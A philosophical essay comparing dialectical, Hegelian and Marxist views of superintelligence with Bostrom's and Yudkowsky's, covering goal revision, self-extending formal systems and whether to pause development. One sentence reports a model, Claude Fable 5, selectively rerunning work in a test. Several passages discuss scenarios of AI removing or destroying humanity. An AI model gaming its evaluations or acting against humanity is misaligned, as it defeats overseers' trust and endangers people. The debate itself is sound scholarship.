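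Le's answer on capitalism is less successful. Negarestani argues that capitalism is not the final form of history, since a community that reasons together can adopt new rules for its economy. Le answers that Land sees capitalism as constantly changing because it keeps destroying its own earlier forms. But Negarestani's point was that people could replace capitalism, and constant change within it does not show that they can't.

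The deepest disagreement is over what counts as intelligence. Negarestani argues that a self-organising process is intelligent only if it can set its own norms and give reasons for them. Land offers Bitcoin as a counterexample. Thousands of computers keep copies of a ledger of every payment and compete to solve mathematical puzzles for the right to add entries. If someone tries to spend the same coin twice, the network rejects the second payment without a bank or a judge. Land concludes that a mechanism can separate the real from the false better than discussion, which is open to bias and error.

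Bitcoin does this only for the question of whether someone has already spent a coin, which its own rules define. It can't verify whether the seller delivered the goods. People also wrote those rules, and in 2017 Bitcoin's users disagreed over how much data each block of the ledger should hold. The mechanism could not settle a dispute about its own rules, so people went back to giving reasons, and the currency split in two.

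Land's argument, however, requires only a process that can outcompete people without any explanation of what it does, so Bitcoin needn't be a mind. Evolution already shows that such a process is possible. Negarestani offers the reassurance that a machine that really used concepts could correct its ideals in discussion with others, but this doesn't cover such a process.

### Can a Marxist want a post-human future?

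Steinhoff argues that Marxism is already transhumanist. Marx denied that humans have a fixed essence and held that social relations, which people can change, make them what they are. On this view, socialists should take over enhancement technologies, because otherwise the owners of those technologies will use them to deepen exploitation.

Noonan (2021), in *Marxist Transhumanism?*, replies that the two projects solve different problems. Socialists want to end exploitation, while transhumanists want to escape the limits of organic life. Noonan counts only the complete escape as transhumanism, a superintelligence with no bodily needs, and he takes the possibility seriously. He gives three reasons why socialists should not pursue it:

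- It would make politics pointless. Theories of justice are about how to share scarce things among beings who need them, and such a mind would need nothing from anyone.
- It is too far off. Noonan expected a superintelligence of this kind to take longer than decades and probably longer than centuries, whereas people struggle politically to improve life tomorrow.
- It would probably not care about human goods. A mind with entirely different needs and powers would have no reason to value what people value, and it might remove us as a nuisance.

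Noonan added the third reason because he accepted that the first two were not enough. Steinhoff could answer those two by saying that a socialist society is the best starting point for a long transition to a post-human one. Noonan replies that a post-human society would not be good for the people making that transition.

Jaffe and Sherburn's extrapolation puts superintelligence only a few years away, which weakens the second reason. If the extrapolation is even roughly right, superintelligence is a matter for present politics, and Noonan's third reason is one for socialists to act on now. The first reason depends on his strict definition. It does not count against Bostrom's posthuman woman who is still fit at 170, because she would still need food, company and a fair share of the medicine.

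Noonan bases his positive case on human needs. He finds three attitudes to technology in Marx. In the manuscripts of 1844, people are both active and dependent, and their needs bind them to one another. In the later economic works, technology shortens necessary labour and expands freedom. In scattered remarks on factory discipline, total automation threatens to turn workers into functions of a machine. Noonan argues that even where Marx is most hopeful about machines, he measures wealth by the needs people can develop and satisfy, so a society that was wealthy in this sense would have no place for someone who needed nobody, however intelligent they were.

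### Ilyenkov's thinking ear

The Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov objected to the very idea of a thinking machine. In the 1960s and 1970s, Soviet cybernetics researchers wanted to make their field part of Marxist philosophy. Some argued that any self-regulating system develops, that development is dialectical, and that computers could therefore model thought. According to *The philosophical disability of reason*, Ilyenkov answered that a dialectic needs a relation to something outside the system. Blood circulation, for example, regulates itself but doesn't think.

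Ilyenkov held that people think together, through language, work and the use of things others have made, and that the brain is only one of the organs they think with. His best example came from a school for deaf and blind children. A former pupil, Alexander Suvorov, was speaking to students when someone asked how his mind could have developed if its contents must come through the senses. Suvorov answered that he saw and heard through the eyes and ears of his friends and of all humankind.

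It follows that copying a brain or its functions would not be enough to produce a thinker. One would have to create a whole civilisation of machines, independent of the human one. Ilyenkov and Negarestani agree that mind is social, but Negarestani thinks machines could join the community, while Ilyenkov ties thinking to needy, mortal bodies that depend on one another because they are weak.

His satire *The Mystery of the Black Box* (1968) shows what he expected from machines. An inventor builds devices that improve themselves, and one of them, a thinking ear, learns to hear everything on the planet. Because space is silent, the ear has nothing left to hear, but its program still requires it to improve. The machines solve the problem by building a Black Box that swallows every contradiction. They then cut off the inventor's head for thinking too much and replace it with a device that stores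 data.

Like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips, the ear has no reason to stop, but Ilyenkov draws a different moral. A person who met such a contradiction could question the aim, whereas the machines can only remove the contradiction. Today's language models are less brittle, since they learn from texts that contradict one another and keep working. It is harder to say whether they ever question an aim, which bears on the difference between intelligence and wisdom.

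Ilyenkov's argument is about what counts as thinking. Language models already depend on the social activity he described, because they learn from what people have written, and they have proved theorems that people could not. He could say that they borrow our thinking without doing any of their own. Such a system might still outperform people in virtually every field, so his argument gives no reason to expect that superintelligence in Bostrom's sense will never arrive.

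### Who gains from the word

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, calls talk of superintelligence "politics masked as predictions" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025). He argues that executives who warn that AI could destroy humanity are often racing to build it, and that they attract investment and deflect regulation by presenting themselves as the only people responsible enough to do so.

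O'Sullivan objects most strongly to claims that superintelligence is inevitable. He writes that when executives say nobody can stop progress, they mean nobody can stop them. He notes that researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. The date is always close enough to justify spending but too distant for anyone to be held accountable yet. Meanwhile, warehouse workers take orders from algorithms, and hundreds of thousands of content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, look at violent and abusive material for low pay.

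His argument about inevitability is good, and it applies to Land and Sutton as much as to executives. But how people use an idea is poor evidence of whether it is true. Good and Vinge wrote about superhuman machines before anyone could raise billions by promising them, and some people who warn about superintelligence want to ban its development, which would cost the companies a great deal. Earlier forecasts failed, which is a reason to distrust confident dates, but that doesn't show the latest forecasts are wrong.

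*Inhuman Power* had already answered a similar argument from the left. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff agree that employers use the prospect of automation to intimidate workers, but they criticise writers who focus on the hidden human labour behind AI, because this can lead them to underestimate what the machines can do. The proofs of 2026 support that criticism. A union that treated AI only as a bluff would be badly prepared if the technology worked.

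## Where do the dialectical and standard accounts conflict?

Writers on both sides accept that machines may come to outdo people at nearly everything, but they disagree about what kind of event that would be and therefore about what people should do beforehand. *Artificial Will*, from Negarestani's publisher Urbanomic, contrasts the "orthogonalist" school of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which it calls dominant, with a lesser-known "neo-rationalist" school that includes Negarestani and the philosophers Ray Brassier and Peter Wolfendale. In *The Child is the Parent of the Geist*, a review of Negarestani's book, Moynihan (2019) takes the neo-rationalist side. With the other Hegelian and Marxist writers included, the two sides disagree on five questions.

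| Question | Standard account | Dialectical account |
|---|---|---|
| What develops? | Good: a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" | Sheikholeslam and Rezaee: "the historical movement of reason itself" |
| What drives it? | Bostrom: optimization power, divided by how hard the system is to improve | Marx: capital as "the moving contradiction" |
| How sure is it? | Chalmers: it will come "absent defeaters" | Sheikholeslam and Rezaee: it is "a dialectical necessity" |
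| Are goals independent of reason? | Bostrom: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal | Negarestani, as Moynihan quotes him: an AI with the full range of human conceptual abilities has "neither indelible norms nor fixed goals" |
| Does what follows preserve humanity? | Yudkowsky: a future without a detailed inheritance of human values would hold almost nothing worth having | Moynihan: post-human minds would be "bound to remember and recollect us" |

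Land's view fits neither account. He thinks a historical process is becoming intelligent, but he finds no contradiction in it and expects nothing human to survive.

On the first two questions, both sides can be right. Engineers build AI systems in competing firms, using knowledge from earlier generations, so a system can be a product of both engineering and history. Moynihan also separates the causes of something from the reasons for it. A neuroscientist might explain every movement of a judge's lips during a verdict without saying whether the law supports it. Bostrom's ratio is about causes, whereas Negarestani gives reasons when he presents AI research as the latest stage of a project that began when people first used artificial means to think.

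### Do they describe the same process?

Sheikholeslam and Rezaee claim that the dialectical and standard accounts are more than compatible. They trace the idea of a singularity from von Neumann through Good, Vinge and Kurzweil to Bostrom and Chalmers, and argue that feedback loops in machines match the structure of life and self-consciousness in Hegel. But if both accounts described one process, they should agree about what counts as a step in it, and they don't. A chip that halves the cost of running AI models is a step towards an intelligence explosion, because a laboratory can then run twice as many automated researchers. It doesn't mean that any idea has broken down or that any community has changed its view of itself. When a king's subjects came to see themselves as citizens, that was a step in the history of Geist, though it made nobody better at designing machines. Some events are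 steps in both histories, such as the invention of calculus, which resolved old puzzles about motion and made people much better at solving problems.

The accounts also use "self" differently. In both, a system works on itself and starts the next round from the result. In recursive self-improvement, the measure of success normally stays the same while the system changes, but in Hegel the measure can fail too. For example, a student who sets out to win arguments may find that winning by tricks leaves him unsure whether he was right, and come to care about the truth instead. He may now win fewer arguments, but he has changed his aim because of a problem he found in it.

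The dialectical and standard accounts differ on how a system can change its own measure of success. The Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. It can adopt new values, but Schmidhuber allows this "only if [they] are provably better according to the old ones". Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, cite this rule as a limit they want to overcome. The two accounts share only a loop in which a system is its own object, and the paper tries to add what Hegel had and the Gödel machine lacks.

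### Sublation as a chain of formal systems

Hegelich and colleagues, most of whom work at the company GaiaLogic, propose a design for an AI that could keep extending itself. They model a mind as a formal system, which consists of a language, axioms and rules of proof. The system must be free of contradictions and able to express basic arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, it can then neither prove nor refute some of its own sentences. One link of the chain forms as follows:

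1. The system tries to settle a question, x. Suppose it shows that x is true exactly when two smaller statements, b and c, are both true. It then proves c and gets stuck on b.
2. If no proof within the system can settle x, no proof can settle b either, because settling b would settle x.
3. The system takes its own failed proof as something to reason about, and constructs two possible successors. One adopts b as a new axiom and the other adopts the negation of b. Either successor settles x.
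4. A selection step picks one of them, although nothing the old system can prove favours either.
5. The new system can describe the old one, including the failed proof. It has undecidable sentences of its own, so the process can start again.

The paper calls the chain "a formal analogue of Aufhebung", Hegel's term, translated as "sublation". Each successor removes its predecessor's limit and keeps a description of that predecessor in a richer language.

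The mathematics establishes that when a system breaks an undecidable question into smaller ones, at least one of those must also be undecidable. The failed proof therefore points to at least two ways forward, or eight if there are three independent open premises. A Gödel machine would gain nothing from such a failure.

The system can't always tell whether a premise b is undecidable or just unsolved so far. If b turns out to be provable, the successor that adopted its negation is inconsistent. Hegelich and colleagues therefore want the system to explore several successors in parallel and drop those that turn out to be inconsistent.

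The model also leaves out the contradiction that Hegel thought drives a dialectic. For Hegel, the thought of pure being breaks down because it turns into its opposite, whereas the formal system has to be consistent and advances because of a gap in what it can prove. The paper quotes Hegel on how a self-contradictory thing resolves itself and applies his words to an unproved sentence. This substitution is unavoidable in ordinary logic, because a contradictory system can prove every sentence.

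The model also does not show that the chain has to continue. Early in the paper, Hegelich and colleagues write that recursion is "forced by structural incompleteness". They later state that their result shows only that the sequence can go on indefinitely, and that its members need not differ in any way a reader would call progress. To make the sequence continue, they add a rule that an engineer would have to build into the system. The rule starts an extension when the system has nearly exhausted what it can settle, and they assume that a suitable successor will be available.

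Hegelich and colleagues also assume, as a condition for lasting novelty, that each extension adds information that nobody could compute from the earlier ones by a short rule. Without this condition, a trivial program could produce an endless chain of systems, each adding the axiom that the one before it is free of contradictions. Every system would settle a question its predecessor could not, but none would be any better at physics or at designing machines.

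They then prove that no fixed program running without outside input can meet the requirement. The program and the number of steps it has run completely describe everything it has produced so far. If the program is a million bits long and each extension adds one bit of new information, then soon after the millionth step the history would contain more information than its complete description, which is impossible.

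This theorem is a problem for the view that a dialectic moves entirely by itself. Lasting novelty, in the paper's sense, has to come from outside, for example from the environment or from other agents that attend to different things. Adding more agents is not enough, because a finite group of fixed agents is itself a fixed system. Hegelich and colleagues therefore give their agents a shared external memory with no fixed size limit, similar to the role writing plays for humanity. This lets the group accumulate what it learns, but new information still has to come from outside.

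The paper has one formula about speed. If each step of reasoning halves the system's distance from the best state it can reach with its present axioms, a system that starts at a distance of 1 takes seven steps to get below 0.01. The formula doesn't include the length of a step or the time needed to build a successor, so it can't be used to predict a date. Its connection to existing AI is also loose, because a language model is not a consistent set of axioms. Hegelich and colleagues accept that their guarantee that some questions will always stay open doesn't cover architectures outside their conditions.

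### Can a reasoner keep a fixed goal?

On the fourth question, the two sides predict different behaviour. Moynihan thinks that fears of a paperclip machine result from confusing two meanings of "possible". Something can be possible because it could exist or happen, while a statement or action can be possible because it is consistent with the rules one accepts. The rule against contradicting oneself still applies however often people break it, so no count of what people do can capture it. Moynihan argues that thinking depends on such rules, because without them nobody could be wrong. If one treats intelligence only as a power to bring things about, a greater intelligence is one that brings about more, which leads one to imagine a maximiser. He blames this view on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as a capacity for instrumental reasoning.

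Moynihan argues that a real general intelligence must be able to ask whether its goals are right, so it could not remain a paperclip maximiser even if its makers had built it to be one. As with the superwisdom thesis, refusing to call a machine "intelligent" would not make it less dangerous. Moynihan also needs to show that nothing could outperform people in every area without holding itself to norms. That is a claim about what is possible, and an analysis of how rules work does not establish it.

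Hegelich and colleagues are closer to Bostrom than one might expect, because they too hold that intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals. A system might start out trying to preserve life, gain knowledge or do something else entirely. They want it to be able to revise its goals, so they give it a standing directive to construct new purposes whenever the old ones stop being productive. But that directive is itself a goal that the designers chose, and a system without it could still be a paperclip machine.

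They include it on the grounds that a fixed purpose limits what a system treats as relevant, so its performance must eventually level off. But performance could level off far above the human level, as it has for chess programs, which have only one purpose. A narrow goal can also make many things relevant. Someone who wanted as many paperclips as possible would have to learn metallurgy, economics and a good deal about people.

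Revisable goals also carry a risk. A Gödel machine is predictable in at least one respect, because it must prove that any new measure of success is better by the old one. A system that can adopt new purposes without such a proof might abandon good goals as well as foolish ones.

### Does "quantity into quality" say more than a threshold?

In growth models, a change in quantity can also become a change in kind. In Ord's equation, the growth rate falls if the exponent r is just below 1 and rises if r is just above 1. The model specifies where the threshold lies and what happens on each side of it, which Hegel's principle does not.

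Hegel's principle, however, allows for a change after which the old measure no longer fits. Sheikholeslam and Rezaee cite a passage of the *Science of Logic* in which Hegel says that gradual change concerns only the outer side of a thing, and that a change of quality interrupts it with a leap. Sums per second, for example, is a good measure of a pocket calculator but a poor one of a language model, although both run on arithmetic. In Ord's equation, by contrast, A measures the same thing on both sides of the threshold. Growth modellers already have a problem with measurement, since they have no agreed measure of intelligence.

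The principle is therefore a fair warning that a curve may stop measuring what matters. It gives no forecast of when that will happen.

### Objections on each side

The idea of dialectical necessity is weak because it comes with no rates, no conditions and no account of what would prove it wrong. By contrast, someone who expects an explosion on Ord's model has to say that r is above 1, and data can count against that. Sheikholeslam and Rezaee write that the singularity is "not a future-oriented event", so no missed deadline can refute their claim, but the claim is also useless for planning. A Hegelian can answer that necessity becomes visible only afterwards, when people can see how one stage led to the next. That is a reasonable view of history, but it implies that nobody can yet know that superintelligence is necessary.

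Hegelich and colleagues do better, because their model includes a way for a group of agents to fail. If the agents come to share the same purposes and pursue the same possibilities, they stop telling each other anything new, and the group can do no more than one member. The researchers worry that training many systems on similar data with similar rewards could push AI in this direction, though they don't say it must. The warning is relevant to DeepMind's "super-collective" of nearly identical copies. Copies working in different places would still bring back different information, so the risk is greatest when agents share their data as well as their design.

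Moynihan objects that the standard account turns intelligence into a quantity, so that "more is always the answer". In 2019 he ridiculed the hope that enough data and computing power could solve general intelligence by brute force. The proofs of 2026 weaken this objection, because systems that owe much to scale now meet the strict standards of correctness in mathematics. However, current systems don't always apply such standards to their own work, as Claude Fable 5's selective reruns in Epoch's test showed. Bostrom and the DeepMind group can also avoid most of the objection by comparing performance task by task, which doesn't require measuring intelligence as a single quantity.

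A second complaint is that the standard account treats the human being as fixed. *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit* explains that Negarestani's book treats the human as non-essential and open to change, and Moynihan quotes his remark that "to be human is the only way out of being human". If people are constantly remaking themselves, the standard a machine must surpass keeps changing. DeepMind's definition addresses this by limiting the human experts to the technology of 2010, because people and their tools keep changing. Using a fixed standard does not imply that human nature is fixed. Bostrom also expects that people may change a great deal and hopes that many will.

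The complaint applies more strongly to Yudkowsky, who wants human values to survive in detail, although he too allows people to become something they could not recognise today. His fear that a superintelligence would kill everyone does not depend on a theory of human nature.

### A danger to avert or a task to take up

Moynihan writes that people need not see AGI as "tenebrous doom", a dark fate, and can answer it "as the summons to a tenacious task". He compares the prophets of doom to Mr Mystic, a character in an 1817 satire who lives on a foggy island and shuts his eyes whenever the sun comes out. Moynihan thinks that Land, who looks forward to humanity's replacement, and Bostrom, who dreads it, both give up too early on working out what a better mind would be.

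For Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the urgent task is to stop anyone from building a superintelligence before people know how to control its goals. For Negarestani, the task is closer to education. His book follows an imagined infant AI named Kanzi as it grows into a reasoner that can take responsibility for its judgements. Kanzi first learns words such as "must" and "could", because a mind can't follow a rule unless it can consider how things might have been otherwise. It also needs other agents who correct it and whom it can correct.

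These programmes could support each other. An AI that accepted correction for good reasons would be much safer than one that concealed its aims, and researchers might learn something about alignment by trying to raise one. But the programmes conflict over what to do while nobody knows how to raise such an AI. Bostrom's fears are a reason to wait, while Moynihan holds that "to think is to risk", because people improve their judgements only by exposing them to possible refutation.

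That is a good defence of taking risks we can learn from. It does not cover human extinction, which would leave nobody to correct the mistake. Moynihan acknowledges this danger, saying that what people think about intelligence may now have extinction-level consequences. But his own argument gives him a reason to treat irreversible risks differently from others.

The dialectical and standard accounts also disagree about what would count as success. Moynihan describes rationality as "irreducible to the lives, and even the species, that presently uphold it", and hopes that people will create something that makes them worth remembering. The formal version of sublation also keeps the past as a memory. A successor must be able to describe its predecessor but need not agree with it or keep it running. An AI trained on human writing already nearly meets that condition. Being remembered would not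 reassure anyone who wants humanity itself to survive, because a successor could destroy humanity and still remember it.

### Does believing in necessity weaken the case for stopping?

If superintelligence will come whatever anyone does, a permanent ban is futile, but delay could still be worthwhile. For example, if building it this decade carried a 20% risk of catastrophe and waiting twenty years would cut that risk to 10%, there would be a reason to wait. To rebut this, a defender of the dialectical account would have to show that the date and manner of arrival are also fixed, and no dialectical author tries to show this.

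The belief that superintelligence is inevitable can help bring it about. A laboratory that thinks its rivals will build superintelligence anyway has a reason to build it first, and its rivals can reason the same way. Each then takes the others' haste as evidence that nobody could have stopped the process.

Moynihan calls the artificial development of intellect the "non-optional continuation of the Enlightenment's rational project", but he also attacks the idea that superintelligence will arrive by "hydraulic fate" without hard work. It is non-optional in the way that keeping a promise is, since people ought to do it but can fail to. On this view, stopping would be possible but wrong, which is a more serious objection to a permanent ban than the claim that a ban would fail.

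Moynihan's task is a much weaker objection to a temporary prohibition than to a permanent one. A duty to bring up a child well does not require anyone to have a child this year, and people who took the duty seriously might wait until they could manage it. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a prohibition only until certain conditions were met, so someone who accepts Moynihan's task could sign it.
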